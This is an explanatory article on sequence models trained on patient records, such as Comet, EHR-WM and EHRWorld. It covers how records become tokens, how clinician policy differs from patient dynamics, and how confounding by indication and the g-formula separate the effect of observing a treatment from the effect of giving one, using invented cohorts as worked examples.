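# Imitative and optimal treatment policies learned from patient records

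## What a patient record contains and how a model learns from it

An electronic health record is the file a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. It lists visits, diagnoses, test results, drug orders and procedures, most of them with a code and a time. Hospitals keep these files for treatment and billing, but researchers also train sequence models on them. These models are neural networks like the ones behind chatbots, but they work with medical events instead of words. Given a patient's record so far, the model assigns a probability to each event that might come next.

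The next entry in a patient record depends on how the patient's condition changes and what clinicians decide to do about it. A model that has learned to continue records has therefore learned something about both illness and medical practice. Its users can simulate patients, predict what clinicians will do, or derive a rule for choosing treatments, called a policy. An imitative policy selects the treatments that clinicians in the records chose, while an optimal policy selects those with the best expected outcome, and the two can differ for the same patient.

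### From a hospital stay to tokens

In *Event Stream GPT*, McDermott, Nestor and colleagues (2023) call this kind of data an event stream. It is a sequence of events at irregular times, and a single event may include several tests, diagnoses and prescriptions. The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is a common file format for such streams. Its core is a table with four columns: the patient, the time, a code for what happened, and a number if there is one. According to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*, 21 institutions in 12 countries have adopted the format.

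The table below shows an invented patient's stay as an event stream. She is 67, arrives short of breath and is found to have pneumonia. The last column lists the tokens, the discrete symbols that a sequence model takes as input and produces as output. They follow the scheme that *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes for Comet, a model from the records company Epic that is now called Curiosity.

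| Time | Event | Value | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:10 | Inpatient stay begins, shortness of breath | | inpatient start; general medicine; shortness of breath |
| Day 1, 08:10 | Diagnosis J18.9, pneumonia | | J18; 9 |
| Day 1, 08:50 | Lactate blood test | 3.4 | time gap; lactate; ninth decile |
| Day 1, 09:30 | Order for ceftriaxone, an antibiotic | | time gap; J01; DD; 04 |
| Day 1, 15:30 | Lactate blood test | 1.6 | time gap; lactate; fifth decile |
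| Day 4, 11:00 | Inpatient stay ends | | time gap; inpatient end |

Six events have become 17 tokens. Diagnosis and drug codes are split into tokens by the levels of their hierarchy. For example, J01 stands for antibacterial drugs, DD for one family of them, and 04 for ceftriaxone. Waxler and colleagues sort all the recorded values of a numerical test into ten bins of equal size and keep only the bin. Another thirteen tokens stand for lengths of time, from a few minutes to six months. The vocabulary has 7,105 entries.

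Other schemes are possible, and the choice affects how well the model predicts. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of one model on the records of a Toronto children's hospital and compared them on 74 prediction tasks. Combining a test and its value into one token ("lactate, ninth decile") gave better predictions than using two separate tokens on 73 of the 74 tasks, and training took 39.5% less computation. Some versions also kept more of the hospital's workflow, representing a blood test as three events (the order, the collection of the sample and the result), while others kept only the result.

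An event can appear in the stream earlier or later than the clinician learned of it. Comet's source data give only a date for each diagnosis, so Waxler and colleagues put diagnoses at the start of the visit. Pneumonia therefore comes before the first blood test in the table, though the doctor may have diagnosed it hours later. Lab results appear at the time of the blood draw, before anyone could have seen them. McDermott and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public dataset on about 300,000 patients of a Boston hospital. In that dataset, diagnoses carry the time of discharge, so the same pneumonia would come at the end of the stay. Anyone who wants to know what the doctor knew when ordering the antibiotic has to correct for these timing differences in either dataset.

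Tokenization leaves out much of what happens at the bedside. Comet's token stream excludes clinical notes, images, vital signs, allergies and drug administration, so it contains an order for ceftriaxone but not whether a nurse gave it. *Representation Before Training* (2026), a benchmark of tokenization schemes, notes that no later step can recover information that tokenization discards.

### History, action, observation and policy

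The history h_t is everything in the record up to a decision at time t. The action a_t is the treatment or order the clinician then chooses, and the observation o_{t+1} is what the record next shows about the patient. At 09:30 on the first day, the invented patient's history runs from her arrival to the first lactate value, the action is the order for ceftriaxone, and the next observation is the lactate value of 1.6. An outcome is an observation people care about for its own sake, such as death within 30 days.

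A policy gives the probability of each action for each history. The clinician policy, p(a_t | h_t), is the average policy of the clinicians in the records. If 70 of 100 patients with a given history received ceftriaxone, it assigns the drug a probability of 0.7. That figure could come from 100 doctors who were all somewhat unsure, or from 70 who always prescribe the drug and 30 who never do. Statisticians call p(a_t | h_t) the propensity. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, it is called the behaviour policy, the term used in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024).

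A single entry in a patient record can contain both an action and an observation, even though the two are distinct in theory. A lactate test consists of the clinician's decision to test and a value from the patient's blood, and the decision is informative before the value arrives. In *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) followed one patient's predicted risk of death, intensive care or a long stay, token by token. When the token for a lactate test appeared, the risk rose from 0.41 to 0.56. The next token put the value in the ninth decile, and the risk fell back to its earlier level.

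The same pattern holds across large numbers of patients. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with different odds of surviving three years, whatever the result. Of the 174 tests for which they could compare timing with results, the time of the order predicted survival better than the result did in 118. Sick patients also have longer records. Among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found about five times as many days with lab results in a severely ill group as in the healthiest one. A model can therefore predict patients' outcomes rather well from signs of how worried their doctors were.

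### One sequence, two factors

Write the record of a stay as an alternating sequence o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, and so on up to a last action a_T and a last observation o_{T+1}. The chain rule of probability states that the probability of any sequence is the product of the probabilities of its elements, each conditional on all the elements before it. What comes before a_t is by definition the history h_t. What comes before o_{t+1} is that same history plus the action a_t. Putting these in gives

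p(o_1, a_1, …, a_T, o_{T+1}) = p(o_1) × ∏_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t | h_t) p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

The term p(o_1) describes patients on arrival. Inside the product, p(a_t | h_t) is the clinician policy, and p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) is the patient dynamics, which describe what is observed next in patients with this history who received this action. The derivation makes no medical assumption because the chain rule holds for any sequence.

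In *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment*, Chan, Bica and colleagues (2021) built a generator of synthetic patient data that models the policy and the dynamics separately. A user can therefore change how the simulated clinicians treat patients without changing how the patients respond. They point out that ordinary generators of medical time series don't separate the two. In *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning*, Knecht, Zink and colleagues (2025) add a factor for how patients are assigned to clinicians. This lets them estimate a separate policy for each clinician, whereas p(a_t | h_t) gives only the average.

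Next-event training does not make the split. It adjusts the model's parameters until the tokens that actually came next receive as much probability as possible, which amounts to maximising the logarithm of the product above:

log p(o_1) + Σ_t log p(a_t | h_t) + Σ_t log p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

The two sums have the same weight in the total. Better predictions of the hospital's prescribing habits improve the score just as better predictions of the patient's decline do, and the model uses the same parameters for both. The data also don't label entries as actions or observations, so the model estimates both factors without labeling either. MEDS has one code column for both diagnoses and medications, and McDermott and colleagues list laboratory tests, procedures, medications and diagnoses together under the heading "Measurements/Actions".

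Someone who knows the codes can partly sort the tokens afterwards into clinicians' actions and facts about the patient. In Comet's vocabulary, 289 tokens are for medication orders and 1,500 are for procedures, together about a quarter of the total, and most of these are plainly actions. A lab test takes two tokens, one for the name of the test, which the clinician chooses, and one for the decile of the result, which depends on the patient. The fused encoding that did so well in the Toronto comparison combines the two into one token, so the probability that a clinician runs the test is the sum of the probabilities of its ten possible tokens. The 2,429 diagnosis tokens are harder to classify because a diagnosis depends on the patient's condition but enters the record only when a clinician makes a judgement and writes it down.

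Some recent models separate the patient's state from the clinicians' actions in advance. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, divide MIMIC-IV stays into six-hour windows. Vital signs, lab values and demographics make up the state, and five classes of medication make up the actions. Their network predicts only the next state, given the current state, its recent change and the actions. However, the state also records whether each measurement was taken, so it includes clinicians' decisions to test.

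A model can also be trained without treatment data. Delphi, the model in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, predicts diagnoses and death and has no treatment tokens. It therefore doesn't explicitly model clinicians' treatment choices, but the people in its data still received care. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, therefore warns against reading such trajectories as the course of untreated disease.

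### Three uses of one model

The split shows what a user can do with a trained model, and what has to be true for each use to work.

To simulate a patient's future with the model, one samples an action from the clinician policy and an observation from the patient dynamics, adds both to the history, and repeats. Each simulated future is called a rollout. Many rollouts from the same history show how such patients tend to fare when treated by clinicians like those in the records. This requires that new patients and current practice resemble those in the records and that errors not accumulate too much over many steps, but it does not require the user to know the treatments' effects.

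A model that predicts clinicians' actions needs only p(a_t | h_t), the probability of an action given the patient's history. Its forecasts are good if they match what clinicians go on to do. Using the same forecasts as advice turns the model into a policy, and training a model for this purpose is called behaviour cloning. This use also assumes that the recorded practice was worth copying.

A recommender compares candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and proposes the best one, so someone has to choose the outcome it aims for. It also relies on the patient dynamics learned in training, p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), which describe patients whose clinicians had reasons for choosing a_t. But the recommender has to predict what would follow if someone gave the treatment regardless of those reasons. Setting an action this way is called an intervention, written do(a), and the corresponding prediction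 is p(o_{t+1} | h_t, do(a_t)). These two predictions can differ greatly. Lee and colleagues say that their model's rollouts under alternative actions do not estimate the treatments' causal effects.

The usual reason for the gap is confounding by indication, the bias that arises because sicker patients receive different treatments. Adjusting for severity removes this bias where the record captures severity well, but *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for researchers on drug effects in populations, lists disease severity among the things that routine data often record incompletely. A comparison of treatments also requires overlap, which means that clinicians must sometimes have given each action being compared to each kind of patient. In symbols, 0 < p(a | h) < 1. *So Many Choices*, a guide to adjustment methods, gives common support and positivity as other names for this condition. Without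 overlap, the records contain no cases that show what the missing action would have done, so the model has to extrapolate.

### An invented cohort

For example, suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, and a clinician must decide whether to give each one a certain drug. 500 are severely ill and 500 are mildly ill. The clinician can see how ill each patient is, but nobody records it, and the patients' histories are otherwise the same.

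The omission is realistic. *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records*, a study of cancer treatment, notes that surgery tends to go to younger or healthier patients, and that the coded part of the record may not capture all the differences between patients who have surgery and those who do not. In the invented cohort, by contrast, the drug goes mainly to the sick.

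The drug lowers the risk of death from 60% to 40% in severely ill patients but raises it from 4% to 10% in mildly ill ones. Clinicians give it to 90% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones.

| | Patients given the drug | Deaths among them | Patients not given the drug | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 180 | 50 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 10 | 400 | 16 |
| All | 550 | 190 | 450 | 46 |

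Of all the patients, 236 (23.6%) died. The records contain only the bottom row. The clinician policy estimated from that row gives every patient the drug with probability 0.55, although no clinician made decisions that way. Overlap holds in both groups, since some severe patients went without the drug and some mild ones received it. Confounding by indication is strong because 450 of the 550 treated patients were severely ill, compared with 50 of the 450 untreated.

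If severity is known, the best rule is to treat only the severe patients. Of the 500 severe patients, 200 would then die, and of the 500 mild ones, 20. That makes 220 deaths, or 22%, and no rule can be expected to do better, because this one picks the lower risk in each group. Only someone who can see the patients can follow it. The clinicians in the example can see them, but they still lose 16 more patients than they would under this rule. Ten of these extra deaths are among the 50 severe patients who did not get the drug, and six are among the 100 mild patients who did.

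## Patient dynamics models: predicting how a patient will change

How a patient fares over the coming weeks depends partly on how clinicians treat them, so a forecasting model trained on patient records must either predict future treatment or take it as an input. A timeline generator predicts the clinicians' orders along with the patient's test results and diagnoses, so it forecasts how the patient will do under usual care. An action-conditioned model takes the treatment from the user and predicts only what the record will show next.

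A generator trained on the invented cohort of 1,000 patients would include the drug in 55% of its simulated futures. Patients would die in 34.5% of the futures with the drug (190 of 550) and in 10.2% of those without it (46 of 450). The overall death rate would be 0.55 × 34.5% + 0.45 × 10.2% = 23.6%, which matches the cohort's true rate. An action-conditioned model would learn the same two rates but report them separately, giving 34.5% if the user enters the drug and 10.2% if not. The two rates differ because of which patients received the drug, not because of the drug's effect.

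A forecast under usual care can be accurate even if the model has learned nothing reliable about treatment effects. But the forecast depends on how clinicians treat patients as well as on how the illness progresses, so a low predicted risk may mean that the disease is mild or that clinicians usually treat such patients in time.

### How Comet produces a forecast

Comet is the largest timeline generator described so far. Waxler and colleagues built it from Epic's Cosmos database, which pools the records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems. They included only adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years, and only visits between January 2012 and April 2025. That left 118 million patients and 151 billion tokens. They trained three versions of the model on a random 90% of these patients and kept the other 10% for testing. The largest version has one billion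 parameters.

Comet can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, and the average patient's history has 1,278. If a history exceeds the limit, the program cuts off the oldest part, including the age and sex tokens at the beginning.

To make a forecast, the program gives the model the patient's history up to the chosen moment. It then generates a rollout by drawing one token at a time at random according to the model's probabilities, usually for up to 2,000 tokens. The rollout might contain three weeks without events, then an office visit, a blood test with its result, and an order for a new drug.

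Each time token covers a range of durations, and the program tracks elapsed time by adding the geometric midpoint of that range. For the longest range, three to six months, the midpoint is √(3 × 6), or about 4.2 months.

One rollout shows only one possible future, so the program generates between 20 and 80 of them, depending on the task, and counts. The probability that an event happens within a time limit τ is

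P = (rollouts with the event by τ) / (rollouts with the event by τ + rollouts that reach τ without it)

Suppose that 12 of 60 rollouts contain a heart attack within two years, 40 reach the two-year mark without one, and 8 run out of tokens first. The estimated risk is 12/52, or 23%, which assumes that the 8 unfinished rollouts would have turned out like the others. But patients who need a lot of care use up tokens faster, so the unfinished rollouts are not a random sample. Waxler and colleagues list this as a problem to fix.

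Estimating risk by counting the rollouts that contain a diagnosis also works poorly for rare events. In one test, about 0.3% of patients developed alcohol use disorder within two years. For a patient with that risk, the chance that none of 60 rollouts contains the diagnosis is 0.997^60, or 84%. Most such patients would get a predicted risk of zero, so the model could not rank them by risk. More rollouts improved the predictions, especially for new diseases, but the gains began to level off at around 64.

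The advantage of this method is that researchers can predict many outcomes from one set of rollouts without further training. From the same simulated years, they can estimate how often a patient will visit the emergency department and whether her kidney disease will progress.

### Results on 78 tasks

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks. For comparison, they trained separate models for each task, mostly logistic regression and decision trees, on up to five million patient histories. Comet matched or beat the best of these specialised models on most tasks. The table gives a few results. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

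| Task | Measure | Comet, largest version | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC | 0.770 | 0.718 |
| Kidney disease worsening from stage 2 to 3 within a year, in type 2 diabetes | AUROC | 0.762 | 0.710 |
| Heart attack within a year, in patients treated for high blood lipids | AUROC | 0.809 | 0.855 |
| Length of hospital stay | Average error, days | 2.85 | 3.34 |
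| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar | Average error, percentage points | 1.21 | 1.05 |

Comet did worse than the specialised models on all eight outcomes for patients with high blood lipids, and Waxler and colleagues don't know why. The poor result for HbA1c is easier to explain, because Comet predicts only the decile of a test result and the program then has to pick a value at random from within that decile.

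Another test measured how well Comet could predict the events of a whole hospital admission from the patient's history, the department and the presenting complaint. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model lists most of the events that occurred and few that did not. Comet predicted lab tests better than diagnoses, scoring 0.899 for lab tests, 0.616 for medication orders and 0.469 for diagnoses. Lab tests are easier to predict partly because many are routine. Repeating the tests in the patient's past record scored 0.595.

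The training and test patients came from the same health systems and the same years, so these results don't show how well Comet would perform in other health systems or after medical practice has changed. Delphi, the disease model without treatment tokens, has been tested in another country. According to *Medical world models in healthcare*, its developers trained it on 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank study and then tested it on 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters.

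Comet also leaves out information that matters for choosing treatments, including notes, vital signs and doses. About 79% of the medication orders in the source data include a dose, but the tokens identify only the drug, so an order for twice the dose looks the same. The published vocabulary has no token for death. Waxler and colleagues leave "what if" questions, such as what would happen if a patient started the diabetes drug metformin today, for future work. Epic's treatment-comparison feature for clinicians, Best Care Choices for My Patient, is based on Cosmos but separate from Comet.

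### Supplying the treatment: EHR-WM

EHR-WM is the action-conditioned network that Lee and colleagues built from hospital stays cut into six-hour windows. It first compresses the patient's state in each window into a list of 128 numbers, z_t. It then predicts the next list from the current one, the previous one and the medications a_t:

ẑ_{t+1} = z_t + F(z_t, a_t) × (z_t − z_{t−1})

The term in brackets is how much the patient has changed since the last window. F is a 128 × 128 matrix that the network computes from the patient's current state and medications. Multiplying the last change by F gives the predicted next change. The model therefore assumes that the patient's next change depends on her last one, and that drugs can speed up, slow down or redirect the change.

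Suppose the model used a single number instead of 128, and that number has risen from 2 to 4, so the last change is 2. If F is 0.5 without a drug, the next value is 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If F is −0.5 with the drug, the next value is 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. But if the number was 4 in both windows, the last change is zero and the prediction is 4 whether or not the patient gets the drug. The model would therefore predict no response when a perfectly stable patient receives a sedative. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a separate term for the drug's effect.

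The action input is also coarse. It records no doses, only whether the patient received any drug from each of five classes: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, vasopressors (which raise blood pressure), painkillers and sedatives. Measurements within a window are averaged, so a blood pressure value can combine readings from before and after the vasopressor that is assumed to affect it.

EHR-WM is very small by current standards, with 4.39 million parameters, and it trained in about 13 hours on one Apple computer. Compared with the best of the patient-record models more than 30 times its size, it was better at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (0.307 against 0.202 on the precision-recall measure), but worse at predicting readmission (0.226 against 0.413).

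Lee and colleagues tested whether the medication inputs mattered by training a version of the model without them. The AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.801 for admission to intensive care and from 0.768 to 0.706 for a long stay. For sepsis it hardly changed (0.786 with the medications, 0.789 without). Part of the improvement from including medications may arise because a prescription is evidence of the patient's condition. For example, clinicians give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure has dropped dangerously, and these patients usually go to intensive care.

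In a second experiment, which came closer to testing treatment effects, Lee and colleagues matched patients who received a treatment with similar patients who did not. When they simulated giving the treatment to the untreated patients, the distance between the two groups' states fell by 13 to 44%. The simulated response to a treatment also correlated more strongly with the observed response to the same treatment (0.40 on average) than with the responses to other treatments (0.25).

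The model has thus learned something specific about each class of drug. But the matching used only recorded information, so the observed difference may still be confounded by indication. A model that reproduces it perfectly will also reproduce any such bias.

### Supplying every order: EHRWorld

In *EHRWorld*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the user control tests as well as treatments. They further trained general-purpose language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 110,513 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, containing about 17.5 million events. They sort the events into inquiries, such as blood tests and physical examinations, and interventions, such as drugs and procedures.

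At each step the user enters a set of orders, and the model predicts the result of each inquiry. When an order is an intervention, the program only adds it to the history, so any effect of the drug can appear only in the results of later tests. This cleanly separates the two factors of a patient record, because the user supplies the entire clinician policy.

For each of the 579 stays in the test set, the models had to predict every result from admission to discharge, using their own earlier predictions as the patient's history. The largest version of EHRWorld got 71.6% of numerical results within 25% of the recorded value, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model not specially trained for the task. The gap was much wider for results in words, such as those of microbiology tests. EHRWorld's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.913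 for these results, compared with 0.553 for GPT-5.2.

These scores probably overstate how well EHRWorld would do with a new patient. At the start of each simulation, the model receives the patient's diagnoses and the reasons for them, which Mu and colleagues extracted from the discharge summary. Clinicians write that summary at the end of the stay, when they know how things turned out, so the model starts with more than was known at admission. GPT-5.2 received the same information, so the comparison between the models is fair.

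### Levels of medical world models

Researchers increasingly call systems like these medical world models, a term borrowed from robotics and game-playing AI, where a world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. *Beyond Generative AI* (Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub, 2025) proposes four levels of these models. Level 1 models predict how a patient will change over time, and level 2 models do so for a given action. Level 3 models compare futures under alternative actions to support a decision, and level 4 models plan or control treatment. The paper places Comet at level 1, along with most work on patient records.

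EHR-WM and EHRWorld appeared later but fit the definition of level 2. Both can also produce the alternative futures of level 3, but they lack evidence that those futures are right. Qazi and colleagues recommend seeking this evidence through natural experiments, matched groups of patients and review by clinicians. Level 4 includes systems such as medDreamer, which learns a treatment policy from simulated patients.

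The levels classify models by the questions users can ask them, and indicate little about how good the answers are. Comet learned from hundreds of times as many patients as EHR-WM, yet it ranks lower because the user cannot set the treatment. *Medical world models in healthcare* therefore assesses clinical evidence separately from capability. It screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met its strict definition of a medical world model. Most of the research it covers is retrospective or preclinical. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, use no levels and instead describe three lines of work that develop side by side: representing the patient's state, modelling how it changes, and supporting decisions.

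### Does knowing the treatment improve the forecast?

An action-conditioned model is only useful if its predictions respond to the action. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) tested this for sepsis before EHR-WM and EHRWorld. It used hourly data on 33,779 intensive care patients from two public datasets. Its models predicted how three illness severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Only some of the models received the doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors that clinicians gave during that time.

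Models given the doses predicted severity about as well as models without them. Park and colleagues then gave the trained models zeros, or doses shuffled among patients, in place of the true doses. The errors changed by at most 0.05 standard deviations for two of the severity scores and 0.1 for the third. A model that makes the same forecast when given another patient's doses cannot help choose a treatment.

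Park and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that clinicians treat similar patients alike, so the patient's state already predicts the dose. They trained other models to predict the doses, and these did rather badly, especially several hours ahead. So clinicians' doses did vary among similar patients, but the variation had no measurable effect on the severity scores. Perhaps a range of doses works about equally well, or perhaps unrecorded differences between patients matter more. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may not have used the doses well.

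Confounding by indication could produce the same result. Sicker patients get more vasopressors, so a high dose would tend to predict a worse outcome. If the drug also helps, the two effects can cancel, and a treatment that works will look irrelevant to the forecast. If a model's predictions barely change with a treatment, that is therefore weak evidence that the treatment does nothing.

### How errors build up

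A next-event model is trained to predict from patients' real histories, but in a rollout it soon has to predict from events it generated itself. If it wrongly generates a diagnosis of heart failure, it will then generate drugs, tests and admissions that fit that diagnosis. The simulated history may also stop resembling anything in the training data, which makes the model's later predictions even less reliable.

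How fast errors grow depends on the dynamics. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and then adds one unit. After ten steps the error is 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹, or about 15.9 units. If each step instead multiplies the existing error by 0.9, the error after ten steps is only about 6.5 units. The matrix F in EHR-WM has a similar effect, because it multiplies the last predicted change along with any error in it.

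Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by training in stages. The model first predicts one window ahead from real data, then two, four and eight windows ahead, relying increasingly on its own predictions. Training failed without this schedule. Even with it, the predicted probabilities generally became less accurate as rollouts grew from one window (6 hours) to ten (60 hours).

Mu and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy directly by comparing predictions from the real history with predictions from a simulated one. With the real history, EHRWorld predicted 80.6% of numerical results to within 25% of the recorded value, and GPT-5.2 predicted 78.9%. In full simulations, these figures fell to 71.6% and 67.4%. Because the two models were nearly equal at predicting the next step, much of EHRWorld's lead in full simulations comes from losing less accuracy over a whole stay.

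Both figures probably make the model look more accurate than it would be at simulating a treatment plan that nobody followed, which is the use that matters most for treatment decisions. The orders in the full simulations came from the real stays, and the clinicians who gave them could see the real patient. If they started a vasopressor on the third day, the patient's blood pressure had probably dropped, and the model could use that order to correct its predictions. It can't correct them this way when the orders come from a plan that nobody followed.

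Comet generates its own orders, so it gets no corrections either, and its results fit a build-up of errors. Waxler and colleagues compared it with specialised models, which predict each outcome in a single step, without a rollout. The comparison covered 14 outcomes in patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or high blood lipids, predicted one year and three years ahead. In 13 of the 14 cases, Comet did worse relative to the specialised model at three years than at one. For worsening kidney disease (stage 3 to 4) in patients with high blood pressure, for instance, its AUROC was 0.040 higher than the specialised model's at one year and no higher at three. The token limit may contribute, since more of the longer rollouts stop early and are left out of the count.

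### Predictions from clinicians' own orders

A model can also be accurate for the wrong reason. The findings of Agniel and colleagues suggest that test orders reflect clinicians' suspicions, and a model that has the orders can use those suspicions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues objected in 2021 that models of patient risk may be "looking over the shoulders of clinicians," as quoted by Park and colleagues.

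Waxler and colleagues measured how much risk Comet assigned to 18 diseases of the liver, pancreas, bile ducts and joints during the year before patients were diagnosed. Many of these diseases take several visits to diagnose. For most of them, Comet gave more than a quarter of the patients at least a 10% risk of the correct diagnosis weeks in advance. By the start of the visit at which patients were diagnosed, the share rose to over half.

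This could mean that Comet detects disease before doctors do, or that doctors were already investigating and Comet picked up on the scans and blood tests they had ordered. Waxler and colleagues say their analysis can't distinguish between the two. Comet did much better on pancreatic cancer (AUROC 0.818) than on acute pancreatitis (0.594), but either explanation could account for the difference. Cancer develops slowly enough to leave early traces in the body and to give doctors time for a long series of tests, while acute pancreatitis comes on suddenly and allows for neither.

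Comet's predictions of length of stay may have a related problem. The model received the patient's primary diagnosis along with the information available at admission, but doctors may only settle on that diagnosis after several days of tests.

Whether it matters that a model relies on doctors' actions depends on how its predictions are used. Any sign of what doctors are thinking can help a hospital predict how many beds it will need next week. But if a model raises an alarm because a doctor ordered a test, the alarm won't help her catch something she has missed.

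The consequences are most serious when a user changes the orders to see what would happen. Deleting the lactate test from the record of the patient Renc and colleagues followed would undo the jump in predicted risk that came with it, but the patient would be just as ill.

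## Observing a treatment and giving one: why the predictions differ

In the invented cohort, 34.5% of the patients who received the drug died, compared with 10.2% of those who did not. Stopping the drug because of these rates would be a mistake, because fewer patients would die if everyone received it than if no one did. If clinicians gave it to all 1,000 patients, 200 of the severely ill and 50 of the mildly ill would die, or 25% overall. If they gave it to no one, 300 of the severely ill and 20 of the mildly ill would die, or 32%.

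| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate among patients whose clinicians chose this | 34.5% | 10.2% |
| Death rate if all 1,000 patients had this | 25% | 32% |

The ranking reverses because the top row compares different groups of patients, while the bottom row compares the same 1,000 patients under two treatments. In the top row, 82% of the patients who received the drug were severely ill, compared with 11% of the others.

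Conditioning on a treatment means looking only at the patients who received it (top row), while intervening means setting it for everyone (bottom row). *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. Its barometer reading is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but breaking the barometer and setting it to zero does not change the pressure.

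### The adjustment formula for one decision

Let s be the severity of the illness, a the treatment and y the outcome. By the chain rule,

p(s, a, y) = p(s) × p(a | s) × p(y | s, a)

These factors describe the mix of patients, the clinicians' prescribing, and the patients' response. An intervention changes only the prescribing. The treatment no longer depends on severity, so p(a | s) becomes 1 for the chosen treatment and 0 for any other. If the other two factors stay as they were, summing over severity gives the adjustment formula:

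p(y | do(a)) = Σ_s p(y | s, a) p(s)

For the drug, this is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 25%. Conditioning gives a similar sum with different weights:

p(y | a) = Σ_s p(y | s, a) p(s | a)

Here the weights are the shares of severe and mild patients among those who received the drug, so the result is 0.4 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.182 = 34.5%.

For a patient with history h, the formula becomes p(y | h, do(a)) = Σ_s p(y | h, s, a) p(s | h). If the history shows how ill she is, only one term of the sum remains, and the result is p(y | h, a), which an ordinary next-event model estimates. Such a model can therefore predict the effect of a treatment correctly without further adjustment, provided that the history accounts for everything that influenced both the clinicians' choice and the outcome.

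The cohort's records don't meet this condition because nobody recorded severity. A second hospital could have 1,000 equally ill patients, with clinicians choosing 550 of them by lottery to receive the drug, and there the drug could raise the risk of death from 10.2% to 34.5%. The two hospitals' records would be identical even though the drug reduces deaths in the first and increases them in the second. Kaddour and colleagues call such an effect unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of data of the same kind can isolate it.

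### The g-formula for a sequence of treatments

A course of care involves many decisions, but the same deletion works. For a fixed plan of treatments a_1, …, a_T, one removes every clinician factor p(a_t | h_t) from the probability of the whole record and keeps the rest:

p(o_1, …, o_{T+1} | do(a_1, …, a_T)) = p(o_1) × ∏_{t=1}^{T} p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

Summing over all the observations that could occur during treatment gives the probability of the final outcome. This is the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins published in 1986. To evaluate a policy instead of a fixed plan, one replaces the clinicians' treatment probabilities with the policy's.

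The sum usually has too many terms to compute. With ten possible results at each of 12 steps, there are a trillion paths. *An Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twin Generator for In Silico Clinical Trial Simulation* (Farzi, Michopoulou and colleagues, 2026) therefore approximates the sum with rollouts that follow the planned treatments, much as EHRWorld's rollouts do when a user enters the orders. Whether the resulting forecast is a treatment effect depends on three assumptions about the data, which *CAETC* (Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney, 2026) sets out.

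One assumption, called sequential ignorability, is that clinicians did not base their choices on unrecorded factors that also affect the outcome. Among patients with the same recorded history, those who received a treatment must have had the same prospects under each option as those who did not. Researchers cannot check this from the records, because the records omit the information needed to test it.

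Overlap must also hold at every step, which is harder with long plans. If half of the remaining patients receive the planned treatment at each of ten decisions, only one in 1,024 follows the whole plan, or about 98 out of 100,000. A model can still produce a forecast by combining steps from different patients, but it relies more on extrapolation.

The last assumption, consistency, is that a patient's recorded outcome under a treatment is what would have happened if someone had assigned the patient that treatment. This requires a well-defined treatment. Comet and EHR-WM do not use doses, so their forecasts for a drug average over the doses clinicians gave, and a different dose could have a different effect.

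### When treatment changes the reasons for the next treatment

The g-formula matters most when a treatment changes the measurement that guides the next treatment, which epidemiologists call treatment-confounder feedback. Nguyen and colleagues simulate this in lung cancer. The larger the tumour has been over the past 15 days, the more likely the simulated doctors are to give chemotherapy, which shrinks the tumour. At the strongest setting, a patient whose tumour has averaged 10 cm has a 90% chance of treatment on a given day, compared with 10% for a patient with a 3 cm tumour.

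A simpler invented example shows why it causes trouble. A lottery assigns 1,000 of 2,000 patients to a first round of chemotherapy. Afterwards, 700 of the treated patients and 300 of the untreated have small tumours. Doctors then give a second round to 80% of patients with large tumours and 20% of those with small ones. The second round lowers the risk of death from 60% to 40% if the tumour is large and from 20% to 10% if it is small. The first round affects survival only by shrinking the tumour.

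| How the death rates are estimated | Both rounds | Neither round | Apparent benefit, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare patients who had both rounds with patients who had neither | 28.9% | 34.7% | 5.8 |
| Compare them within each tumour size, then average over all patients | 25% | 40% | 15 |
| g-formula | 19% | 48% | 29 |

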